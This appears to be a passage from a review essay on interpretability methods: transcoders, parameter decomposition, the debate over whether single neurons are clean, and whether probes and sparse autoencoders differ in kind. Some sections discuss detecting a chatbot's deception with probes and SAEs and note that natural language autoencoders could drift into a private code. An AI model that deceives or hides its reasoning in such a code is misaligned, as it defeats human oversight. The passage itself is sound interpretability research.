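*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared the two methods more directly by training both on the same models and data. A language model described each latent from texts that activated it, and the latent's score measured how well this description predicted its activity on other text. Transcoder latents scored significantly higher, so they are easier to describe. But as the SAEs trained on shuffled weights showed, a good description doesn't prove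 that the network uses what the latent detects.

### The assumption that the computation is sparse

Using an SAE assumes that a few concepts are enough to describe an activation. Using a transcoder also assumes that the MLP's computation is sparse, which may be false even if the first assumption is true. The computation is sparse if a few rules of the form "if this pattern is present, add that vector" are enough to predict the MLP's output on any one input.

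Suppose only one concept is present, with strength s between 0 and 4, and the MLP computes s². A ReLU transcoder has to approximate this curve with straight segments. With one segment for each whole number, it could use

ReLU(s) + 2 · ReLU(s − 1) + 2 · ReLU(s − 2) + 2 · ReLU(s − 3)

At s = 4 this correctly gives 4 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 16, but it uses four active latents for a single concept, and a closer approximation needs more. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a coarser approximation, or latents that divide the range into separate cases, although the MLP treats the range as continuous.

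Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose also introduced skip transcoders, which relax the assumption by adding a linear map from input to output:

ŷ = b + Wx + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The matrix W computes the linear part of the computation, with no limit on how many input directions contribute. Adding W reduced the reconstruction error without making the latents less interpretable, which suggests that sparse rules alone are a poor fit for part of what MLPs compute. However, W is one undivided block that researchers would have to analyse separately.

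### Cross-layer transcoders and missing attention

When several layers gradually strengthen the same concept, separate transcoders for each layer produce a chain of near-duplicate latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with cross-layer transcoders. A latent reads the residual stream at one layer, but can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer m, the prediction is

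ŷ(m) = b(m) + Σ_{ℓ ≤ m} Σᵢ fᵢ(x(ℓ)) dᵢ(ℓ→m)

where dᵢ(ℓ→m) is the direction that latent i of layer ℓ writes into the output of layer m. The team replaced all the MLPs with such a transcoder and drew graphs of how active latents influence each other and the model's answer. For an 18-layer model, their largest transcoder produced the same most likely next token as the original model on about half of a varied set of prompts.

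To make a graph match the original model on a particular prompt, the team added back the transcoder's errors as separate nodes with no explanation attached. They also took the attention patterns from the original model and treated them as constants. An attention head, one of several units that carry out attention in a layer, computes

output at token t = Σₛ A(t, s) · Vx(s)

Here x(s) is the activation at an earlier token s (or at t itself), V is a fixed matrix, and A(t, s) is the share of attention that token t gives to token s. The network computes these shares by comparing activations. Suppose "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower sentence carries the concept "Paris" with strength 2, and a head at the last token gives "Tower" a share of 0.9. If V leaves the concept unchanged, it arrives at the last token with strength 1.8. The graph shows this transfer but not why the share was 0.9 rather than 0.1.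 To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to find the right option and copy its letter, so choosing where to attend may be most of the computation.

An approximation avoids this problem for some simple attention heads. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* studies heads that spread their attention widely and depend little on individual tokens. The network divides raw attention scores by a total to turn them into shares, and for these heads that total stays close to its average. Taking the totals from a representative "calibration text" makes the combined output of several heads an approximately linear summary of the surrounding text. This approximation led to the discovery of the neuron for Commonwealth and American English. It doesn't extend to heads that search for one specific token, and it depends on another choice of data, the calibration text.

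Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies Anthropic's circuit tracing technique to a circuit that researchers had already explained independently. This test is useful because the graph alone can't show whether the transcoder reaches the right output in the same way as the network.

### The same outputs by a different mechanism

Anthropic's *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) demonstrates how a transcoder can fail in this respect. The network to be explained computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

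|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder can copy this mechanism exactly. But when one input appears many times in the training data, the transcoder can learn a latent that detects this input and writes the whole answer at once, even though the network has no such rule.

A version with three numbers shows why training rewards this. Suppose most inputs have a single nonzero entry, either 1 or −1, and the repeated input is (1, 1, 1). A faithful transcoder needs three active latents for the repeated input, one for each entry. A memorising transcoder can add a latent with the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 and the direction (1, 1, 1), and change the latent for a positive first entry to

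ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 1)

with similar changes for the other two entries. The latents for negative entries stay the same.

| Input | Correct output | Faithful transcoder | Memorising transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Correct, one latent | Correct, one latent |
| (0, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Correct, one latent | Correct, one latent |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | Correct, three latents | Correct, one latent |
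| (1, 1, 0), absent from training | (1, 1, 0) | Correct, two latents | (0, 0, 0), no latents |

Both transcoders make no errors on the training data. On the repeated input, the penalty on total strength is 3λ for the faithful one and 1.73λ for the other, where 1.73 is the length of (1, 1, 1). The error appears only on the last input, which would not be in a test set drawn from the same data.

Comparing derivatives can reveal the difference without new data. If the first entry of (1, 1, 1) rises by 0.1, the network outputs (1.1, 1, 1), but the memorising transcoder outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). To fix this, Anthropic proposes training the transcoder to match the network's derivatives as well as its outputs.

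The toy network is much simpler than any language model, so it shows that this failure is possible but not how often it occurs. Arithmetic is a natural place to look for it. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds a month's number to the number of months that have passed. A transcoder could predict the same outputs using a lookup table with one latent for each combination, such as "August and six". A researcher who relied on that transcoder would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the answers.

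### Decomposing weights instead of activations

One response to this problem is to decompose the network's weights, the numbers that specify its computation, because activations are only the results of that computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They write the weights W as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

During training, the components must add up to the original weights. As few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple, which in practice means it reads from and writes to few directions.

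The requirement that the components add up to W makes memorisation harder. A component that maps (1, 1, 1) directly to its answer is not part of the absolute-value network, so other components would have to cancel it. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made such cancellation harder still in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. For each input, their method estimates how important each component is and multiplies the unimportant ones by random factors between 0 and 1. The network's output has to stay nearly the same whatever the factors are. If two components cancelled each other, scaling them by different amounts would stop them from cancelling.

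But the weights don't determine their own decomposition any more than activations do. Take a layer that copies two numbers unchanged. Its weight matrix is the identity matrix, which one can split along the original axes or along the diagonals:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = ½ [1 1; 1 1] + ½ [1 −1; −1 1]

Semicolons separate the rows. Both splits are exact, and each component reads one direction and writes one direction. The input (1, 0) needs only one component of the first split but both components of the second. The method will therefore choose the first split if most inputs lie on the original axes, and the second if most lie on the diagonals.

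Weight decomposition thus assumes that weights are sums of simple mechanisms, few of which matter at once, instead of assuming that activations are sums of a few concepts. Researchers must still choose the number of components, how to balance the training goals, and which texts to use when judging whether a component is important. The method also builds in a definition of a mechanism. If a computation needs many directions at once, the method would either split it into pieces or violate the preference for simplicity.

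The 2025 papers tested their methods on small artificial networks with known mechanisms, so they don't show that weight decomposition works better than transcoders on large language models. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the AI startup Goodfire, treats the approaches as complementary in *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He expects researchers to use parameter decomposition for attention and a method that finds multidimensional subspaces for the residual stream. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already.

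### The dispute over single neurons

If MLPs are already tractable, researchers may not need to replace their neurons with learned latents. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued this as a working hypothesis in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He had helped establish the opposite view in *Zoom In* (2020), a paper about the image model InceptionV1, and later started a project at OpenAI to interpret neurons automatically.

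Cammarata objects that training an SAE means studying a second model, which approximates how the network would look if its concepts were untangled. He argues that researchers accepted this indirect approach because they had misread the early examples. The best known is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes, because it also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. *Zoom In* had also presented a circuit that seemed to spread a car concept over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination and he knows of no other published example.

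He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends its original meaning during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The three patterns look unrelated unless you know how the neuron developed. He blames weak tools and InceptionV1's architecture for the many unreadable neurons in its last layer. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

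The evidence from language models comes from preliminary audits. For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative sides, or "poles", separately.

| Model | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | 1.7 per cent interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | About 70 per cent with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90 per cent with one main job, 7 per cent with two related jobs, 2 to 4 per cent not yet understood |

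For a random sample of 500, chance would usually shift the 70 per cent by no more than about four points. The definition of "one main meaning" matters much more. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a neuron's job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL come from different tools and criteria.

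Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also objected to the definition. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. "Pointed shapes" convincingly describes the neuron that responds to cats and cars because it correctly predicts the neuron's responses to other images. But if researchers can broaden a description until it covers every response, almost any neuron can be said to have one meaning.

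Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear description. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can mean something different in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could together contribute to a harmful plan that neither description mentions.

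Others were more dismissive. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

### Testing neurons by what they do

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, supplied more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the neurons that caused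 them and the neurons that used them. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the others, though the team says some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, since a rough idea of the topic is often enough to rule out random text. In a harder test, the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a replacement could repair.

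Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron's role by its causes and effects, whereas older studies mostly looked at the inputs that activate it. This choice can change whether a neuron appears to have a single role. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" to the model's output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts in their output, but it doesn't provide a single description of the inputs that activate them.

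inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questioned how far the sparsity result extends beyond one model. The pseudonymous team tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The absolute number of neurons nevertheless rose.

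| Model family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The team also found that the router can account for part of the apparent cleanness of mixture-of-experts models. It sends similar tokens to the same expert, so that expert's neurons respond to a narrow range of tokens partly because they receive no others. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The team had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on token identity.

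These counts strengthen Nanda's objection, because explaining a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model could involve 286,000 neurons and their interactions. They don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which the team planned to test separately.

### Clean neurons and superposition

Cammarata presents his results as evidence against superposition, the main reason for training large dictionaries. Superposition among neurons implies that some neurons are polysemantic, because there are more concepts than neurons. Neurons that each respond to one concept would therefore count against superposition within an MLP. The converse does not hold, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, because a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. If two concepts lie along the diagonals of a space with two neurons, both neurons respond to both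 concepts, although there are only as many concepts as dimensions. Rotating the axes is enough to separate them.

Even if most neurons have one main meaning, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, all of which write into a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. If 70 per cent of them, or about 215,000, have one main meaning, there are probably far more meanings than dimensions, even if many neurons share a meaning. Most of their output directions must therefore overlap, and an SAE trained on the residual stream would still have to separate them.

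The consequences for dictionaries therefore depend on the activation site. Cammarata's case is strongest against transcoders and against SAEs trained on neuron activations, such as those of Bricken and colleagues. An MLP neuron, like a transcoder latent, already reads with one set of weights and writes along one direction. If the neuron has a clear meaning, replacing it adds reconstruction error and risks describing a mechanism the network doesn't use. A transcoder could still be useful as a summary, since a few latents may stand for hundreds of neurons that work together. For the residual stream, researchers could try to do without an SAE by tracing what each neuron and attention head wrote, but they would then also need to understand the attention heads.

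Another advantage of neurons over latents is that neurons are part of the network, so two teams studying the same model will have the same list of neurons, whereas two SAEs trained from different seeds can have different latents. The teams could still disagree about what the neurons mean, because they have to decide how strong an activation must be to count, which texts to collect activations from, and whether a description such as "pointed shapes" names one concept or several.

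## Whether the contrast with hypothesis-driven work is one of kind or degree

Researchers who train an SAE choose an encoder, a level of sparsity, a dictionary size, a training text and an activation site before anyone describes its latents. Researchers who train a probe skip several of these choices but have to choose the concept to look for. That choice might make probing a different kind of method, or it might be one more assumption among many. The answer depends partly on how the choices behind an SAE affect concepts that don't fit them.

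### What each choice does to a concept

None of the studies described so far compares all six choices below, so the judgements in the table are the author's own. A choice "excludes" a concept if no single latent can match it, "distorts" it if the latents represent it misleadingly, and "ranks" it if the concept can get a latent but has to compete with other concepts for one.

| Choice | Effect on concepts that don't suit it | Does reconstruction error reveal the problem? | Does a different choice recover what was lost? |
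|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per latent | Distorts: seven separate latents stand for a circle of weekdays | No | Partly, by grouping latents after training |
| Encoder function | Excludes some shapes | Seldom | Yes on artificial data, with an encoder such as SpaDE |
| Sparsity | Distorts: the latent for "short" absorbs "starts with S" | No, and the error can favour the wrong dictionary | A correct L0 does on artificial data, but absorption occurred at every L0 tested |
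| Dictionary size | Ranks by frequency and strength, and distorts some concepts | Partly: the error falls with size, but doesn't show what was missing | A larger dictionary adds rare concepts but merges others |
| Training text | Ranks by frequency | Only on text that contains the missing concept | Largely for refusal, about half for harmful intent |
| Activation site | Excludes concepts that are absent there | No | Yes, at a site where they are present |

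Only two of the choices strictly exclude anything. An SAE trained before the first attention layer can't have a latent for Commonwealth English, and a single ReLU latent can't be active on an inner cluster alone. Each limit depends on a general property, such as location in the network or geometric shape, and leaves an open-ended set of other concepts, whereas a probe can detect little beyond one named concept.

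Training minimises reconstruction error, but that error is a poor guide to these problems. Researchers found most of them by checking for concepts they already had in mind, such as first letters, London boroughs or refusal. Some tests needed no labels, such as comparing dictionaries trained from different random seeds or inserting latents from a larger dictionary. These tests showed that a dictionary was unstable or incomplete, but not which concepts the network uses. Much of what is known about SAEs' assumptions therefore comes from hypothesis-driven work.

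### The argument that all methods depend on theory

Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden if what people observe, or how they describe it, depends on a theory they already hold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this idea to SAEs in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that anyone who uses an SAE commits to the theory that concepts are sparse and linear. Choosing TopK or JumpReLU adds the conjecture that a concept is seldom both weakly active and important. Both functions discard weak scores, so the SAE's code would leave out a weakly active concept even if the network's answer depended on it.

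Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues to support the general point that unsupervised learning needs commitments of this sort. They say researchers may adopt one because they expect it to fit the data or because they expect it to give results that people can understand. A commitment made only for readability is not a hypothesis about the network. If someone limits a code to 40 active latents because nobody can read 400, no discovery about the network could refute the limit. The limit becomes a hypothesis once they treat the resulting latents as the network's own concepts.

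Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call explanations value-laden, because the right amount of detail depends on how someone wants to use them. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". On this view, there is no correct number of latents for San Francisco. One may be enough to detect that a text is about the city, while eleven may be better for studying what the model associates with it.

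In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues more broadly against the "theory-free ideal", the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input. Machine learning is a form of induction, because it draws general conclusions from a limited number of observations. Philosophers since Hume have held that induction requires assumptions beyond the observations, so machine learning requires them too. Andrews supports this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning algorithm beats all others if every possible environment is equally likely. For example, if all 16 four-digit strings of zeros and ones are equally likely, a string that begins 000 is as likely to end in 1 as in 0, so any rule for predicting the fourth digit is right half the time.

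According to Andrews, researchers draw on theory when they formulate a problem, collect data, and design, train and evaluate a model. SAE researchers make choices at all of these points, including evaluation, where they often score latents by how well a language model can describe them. Andrews doesn't regard such input as a defect. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded with the help of explicit biological knowledge, including comparisons of related proteins that suggest which parts touch. Hindupur and colleagues take the same approach when they advise designing encoders around the known geometry of activations.

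These arguments show that SAEs aren't free of theory. They don't show that SAEs and probes differ only in degree, because they apply equally to every scientific method, and we can't use a property that all methods share to determine how two of them differ. Andrews also rejects the idea of a scale between theory and data. Induction always needs both, and on this account neither comes in measurable amounts. Anyone who accepts this can't also claim that an SAE involves less theory than a probe.

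In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) think that philosophers, including Andrews, have too readily found theory everywhere. They use "theory" only for knowledge of the field under study, and argue that people can build a machine learning model without such knowledge but need it to use the model in science. Dictionary learning partly fits this description, since researchers have applied similar methods to natural images, language models and models of biological cells. But interpretability researchers adopted it because of superposition, a theory about neural networks. The algorithm would run without this theory, but researchers would have much less reason to treat its latents as concepts.

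### Supervision without labels in the loss

Researchers can also let the concepts they expect influence an SAE without adding labels to its loss. Suppose a team trains 20 SAEs with different settings and keeps the one whose latents best match the concepts they expected. Those concepts determined which dictionary the team studied, even though no training run used them.

Something similar happens in published work. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso judged the weights for their nested dictionaries partly by how well the latents detected labelled concepts, and Kissane and colleagues advise training on text from the relevant field.

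Counting bits of information gives a rough comparison between this influence and that of a probe's labels. Choosing one SAE out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits, while labelling 1,000 replies "deceptive" or "honest" to train a probe conveys up to 1,000. By this count, the difference is very large but still one of degree. However, the number of bits is a poor measure of a decision's importance. Choosing chat data over the Pile conveys only one bit, yet it largely determined whether an SAE had a latent for refusal.

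Naming the latents brings in prior concepts again. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes an SAE for CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a shared space. The method trains the SAE without labels, but it picks the latents' names from a large vocabulary using CLIP's representations of the words. If the vocabulary has no suitable word for a latent, even the best available name will be misleading. A language model can describe latents without a fixed vocabulary, but its descriptions still depend on the concepts it has learned.

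### Concepts as inputs and outputs

The opposing argument is that an SAE can have a latent for something nobody proposed, because no named concept enters its loss. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, use this to explain why SAEs have done well in some studies and badly in others. They argue that SAEs have mostly failed at tasks that start from a known concept and succeeded at tasks where the concept is an output.

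SAEs failed to beat simpler methods in two large comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat the SAE at making a model mention a chosen concept.

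Peng and colleagues' examples of successful SAE use start with an open question. One study used SAEs to find which concepts in a headline predict how many readers click on it. Another used them to look for the concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Researchers can't answer such questions with a classifier for a chosen concept, such as basketball players, because they would first have to guess which concept to look for.

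Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question. The concept itself may be familiar. A researcher may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks. This claim is more modest than claiming to discover concepts foreign to people, but it is enough to distinguish the two kinds of task. The study of headlines still involves some supervision, because the researchers had to choose an outcome, the number of clicks, and use it to select from the SAE's latents.

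The distinction is also less sharp if a language model proposes the concepts. Peng and colleagues contrast SAEs with concept bottleneck models, networks that base their predictions on a list of concepts chosen in advance. Experts originally wrote these lists, but language models write some recent ones. A researcher could ask for 10,000 candidates, train a probe for each, and find a concept she would never have thought of. Peng and colleagues would still class this as work with known concepts, because the list exists before training. Such a list might well omit a concept as specific as the one behind Bricken and colleagues' third base64 latent.

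Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they cite newer studies with better results. Their distinction therefore concerns which tasks a method can be used for, not how well it performs them. Even an SAE that beat every probe at detecting deception could still return concepts that nobody had named.

### Theory in the background of an exploratory experiment

Biology has a precedent for experiments that depend on theory but test no particular hypothesis. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, compares two studies of yeast cells. These cells make different amounts of certain proteins at different stages before they divide. Cells build proteins from instructions carried by the molecule messenger RNA (mRNA), so changes in mRNA may explain changes in protein.

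In the early 1980s, Hereford and colleagues studied histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. They knew that histone levels changed and wanted to find out whether histone mRNA levels did too. They collected cells every few minutes and measured histone mRNA with a Northern blot, a technique that detects one chosen kind of mRNA at a time. In 1998, Spellman and colleagues used DNA microarrays, glass slides that can measure nearly all of a cell's mRNA at once. They made about 400,000 measurements and found about 800 genes whose mRNA levels varied, compared with about 100 identified in some two decades of work with traditional instruments.

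Franklin distinguishes two roles of theory in these studies. Both teams relied on background theory, including the stages of cell division and the idea that genes act through mRNA. Only Hereford and colleagues also had a "local theory" about the particular thing they measured, histones. Franklin calls the microarray study exploratory because it had background theory but no local theory.

This distinction fits probes and SAEs well. Linearity and superposition belong to the theoretical background, while "this model represents deception at layer 20" is a local theory. A researcher needs the local theory to train a probe but not to train an SAE. On this view, an SAE assumes linearity in the same way that a microarray assumes genes exist, and the assumption doesn't make the method hypothesis-driven.

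But each spot on a microarray slide contains copies of a known gene segment, and its measurement is equivalent to a Northern blot for that gene, so two laboratories with the same slides measure the same genes. SAEs trained from different seeds can have different latents, and nobody has an independent list of concepts to compare them with. In this respect, 10,000 probes for 10,000 listed concepts resemble a microarray more closely than an SAE does. An SAE produces its own list, which makes it more open-ended but also makes the list harder to check.

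Waters (2007), in *The Nature and Context of Exploratory Experimentation*, likewise describes exploratory experiments as typically informed by theory but not driven by it. In a passage that Termine and colleagues quote, Waters defines a theory-directed experiment as one in which "a theory generates expectations about what will be observed". Someone who trains a probe for deception expects deceptive and honest replies to differ along one direction. The theory behind an SAE leads researchers to expect a sparse sum of directions, but not a direction for deception or any other particular concept.

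Waters adds that the distinction has several dimensions, some of them continuous, and that one research programme can include both kinds of experiment. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, also criticise the usual contrast between exploratory and confirmatory research. They think this contrast rests partly on counterintuitive assumptions about exploration.

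Franklin attributes the popularity of exploratory experiments to efficiency. A researcher who can make only one measurement a day needs a hypothesis to avoid wasting it, while someone who can make 25,000 at once can explore without one. SAEs have a similar advantage over probes. Franklin also suggested that researchers might one day use such instruments to test specific theories. Kissane and colleagues did something like this with SAEs when they tested whether latents could reconstruct a refusal direction they already knew. The same SAE can therefore serve an exploratory or a theory-directed study, depending on the researcher's question.

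### A probe and an SAE for deception

Suppose an analyst wants to find out how a chatbot represents its own deception. Before training a probe or an SAE, she has to settle the following points.

| Decision | Linear probe | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Deception, with a definition that settles borderline cases | None |
| Examples | Deceptive and honest replies, with labels | A large amount of text, without labels |
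| Place | A layer and one or more tokens | A layer, usually with all tokens |
| Form | One direction and a threshold | A weighted sum of directions, and an encoder function |
| Number of directions | One | The dictionary size |
| Sparsity | No decision needed | λ or L0 |
| Possible result | A direction with a certain accuracy, or a failure to separate the examples | Thousands of unnamed latents, some of which may relate to deception |

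A linear probe and a latent of a standard SAE both start from a weighted sum of the activation's values, so both would have trouble with a concept that no flat boundary can separate. Because they share this linearity, it can't be what makes one method hypothesis-driven and the other unsupervised.

The SAE requires more assumptions about form than the probe does. The probe needs one direction to separate deceptive from honest replies, whatever else the activations contain, while the SAE works as intended only if whole activations are sums of a few directions. If being theory-laden just meant making many assumptions about how a network stores information, the SAE would be the more theory-laden of the two.

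The probe depends more on assumptions about content. If every deceptive reply among the examples is also false, the probe may learn to detect falsehood. It would then flag honest mistakes and miss true statements chosen to mislead. High accuracy on similar examples would hide this problem, and the analyst would have to think of the distinction between deception and falsehood before she could test for it.

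The SAE might have latents for flattery, role-play and withheld information but none for deception in general. The analyst hadn't proposed this answer, and it could lead her to study three concepts instead of one. It could also mislead her, because the network may have a general concept of deception that was too rare in the training text to get a latent, or that the more specific latents absorbed.

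*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) distinguishes linear probing from SAEs by its need for labels. But an analyst searching 32,768 SAE latents for those related to deception may also need labels. She could read a description of each latent or test each one on labelled replies. If she used labels, she would be testing a hypothesis, as with a probe, but with much less freedom to fit the examples. Picking one of 32,768 latents uses at most 15 bits of information from the labels, whereas training a probe on activations with 4,096 dimensions adjusts 4,097 numbers to fit the labels.

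### Why no single scale orders the methods

If the difference were one of degree, a probe would have more of some quantity than an SAE. One candidate is the number of concepts that a method rules out beforehand, but nobody can compare those totals without a list of all possible concepts. The totals are needed because each method can find concepts that the other can't. A probe for deception rules out nearly all concepts, including some that an SAE can find, while a nonlinear probe can detect a concept that forms an inner cluster, which no single ReLU latent can isolate.

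Another way to order the methods is by who names the concept and when. For a probe, the researcher names it before training. For a bottleneck model, a language model may do so, also before training. In *Discover-then-Name*, the vocabulary is fixed in advance but the names are matched to latents afterwards, and for most SAEs a person or a language model describes the latents without a fixed list. The order is fairly clear, with SAEs at the unsupervised end, but it reflects only how concepts are named. An SAE with an L0 of 5 and one with an L0 of 200 would have the same place in it, even if one of them learned the wrong directions.

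A method also depends less on its assumptions if its results can contradict them, and probes do better than SAEs by this standard. When Li and colleagues failed to find directions for black and white pieces in Othello-GPT, the failure suggested that they had assumed the wrong concepts or the wrong form. SAE training nearly always yields a dictionary, often with interpretable latents even when the transformer has random weights. Engels and colleagues did use SAE latents to find circles, which counted against the assumption of one line per concept, but they had to group the latents before they could see the circles.

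Because these measures disagree, calling SAEs more or less theory-laden than probes is not very informative. This fits Waters's view that the distinction has several dimensions, and it gives some support to Andrews's rejection of a single scale. Whether someone specifies the concept before training is a difference in kind, because training itself can produce a candidate that nobody had in mind only if nobody specified the concept beforehand. SAEs are unsupervised in this sense, but the term doesn't indicate how strongly the assumptions about sparsity, data and form influenced the result.

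### Replacing the sparse code with text

A newer method shows what happens when researchers give up some of those assumptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced an autoencoder whose code is ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer, V, receives an activation x and writes a description z. The reconstructor, R, receives only the description and has to produce the activation:

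Description: z is a text sampled from V(x)

Loss: average over x and z of ‖x − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train R to predict the activation from the text V writes, and train V by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer R's prediction is to the original activation. The loss contains no labels, list of concepts, dictionary or sparsity penalty. R is a language model with a linear map at the end, so the reconstruction doesn't have to be a weighted sum of fixed directions. The researchers present this as an advantage over SAEs, which they describe as limited to a fixed vocabulary of latents.

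Nothing in this loss requires the descriptions to be readable or true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which meaningless strings stand for activations. When the team started from unmodified copies, training was unstable and V wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore gave both copies a supervised start:

1. Cut passages of text off at random points and collect the activation at the last token.
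2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each passage up to that point.
3. Train V to produce the summary from the activation, and R to produce the activation from the summary.

After this stage, the NLAs explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent in the NLAs that the team evaluated. A penalty, common in reinforcement learning, discouraged V from writing too differently from a reference model. The starting examples still influenced V, which continued to write short paragraphs with topic headings in the style of Claude's summaries.

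The exchange of assumptions looks like this:

| | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the description | A few latents with strengths | Several paragraphs of text |
| What is meant to make it readable | Sparsity | Summaries as starting examples, and a penalty on drift |
| Limit on what it can express | Sums of directions in the dictionary | What V can put into words and R can turn back into an activation |
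| Choices that remain | Layer and training text | Layer and training text |
| Naming | After training, by a person or a model | Built into the description |
| Typical error | Merged, split or missing concepts | False details in fluent text |

Using the summaries adds the assumption that a description of the preceding text is a good first approximation to what an activation contains. This is plausible for a topic or a user's apparent native language, but less obvious for an intermediate step in a calculation, which may not appear in any summary. The team also scales all activations to length one, so the descriptions don't have to preserve differences in activation length.

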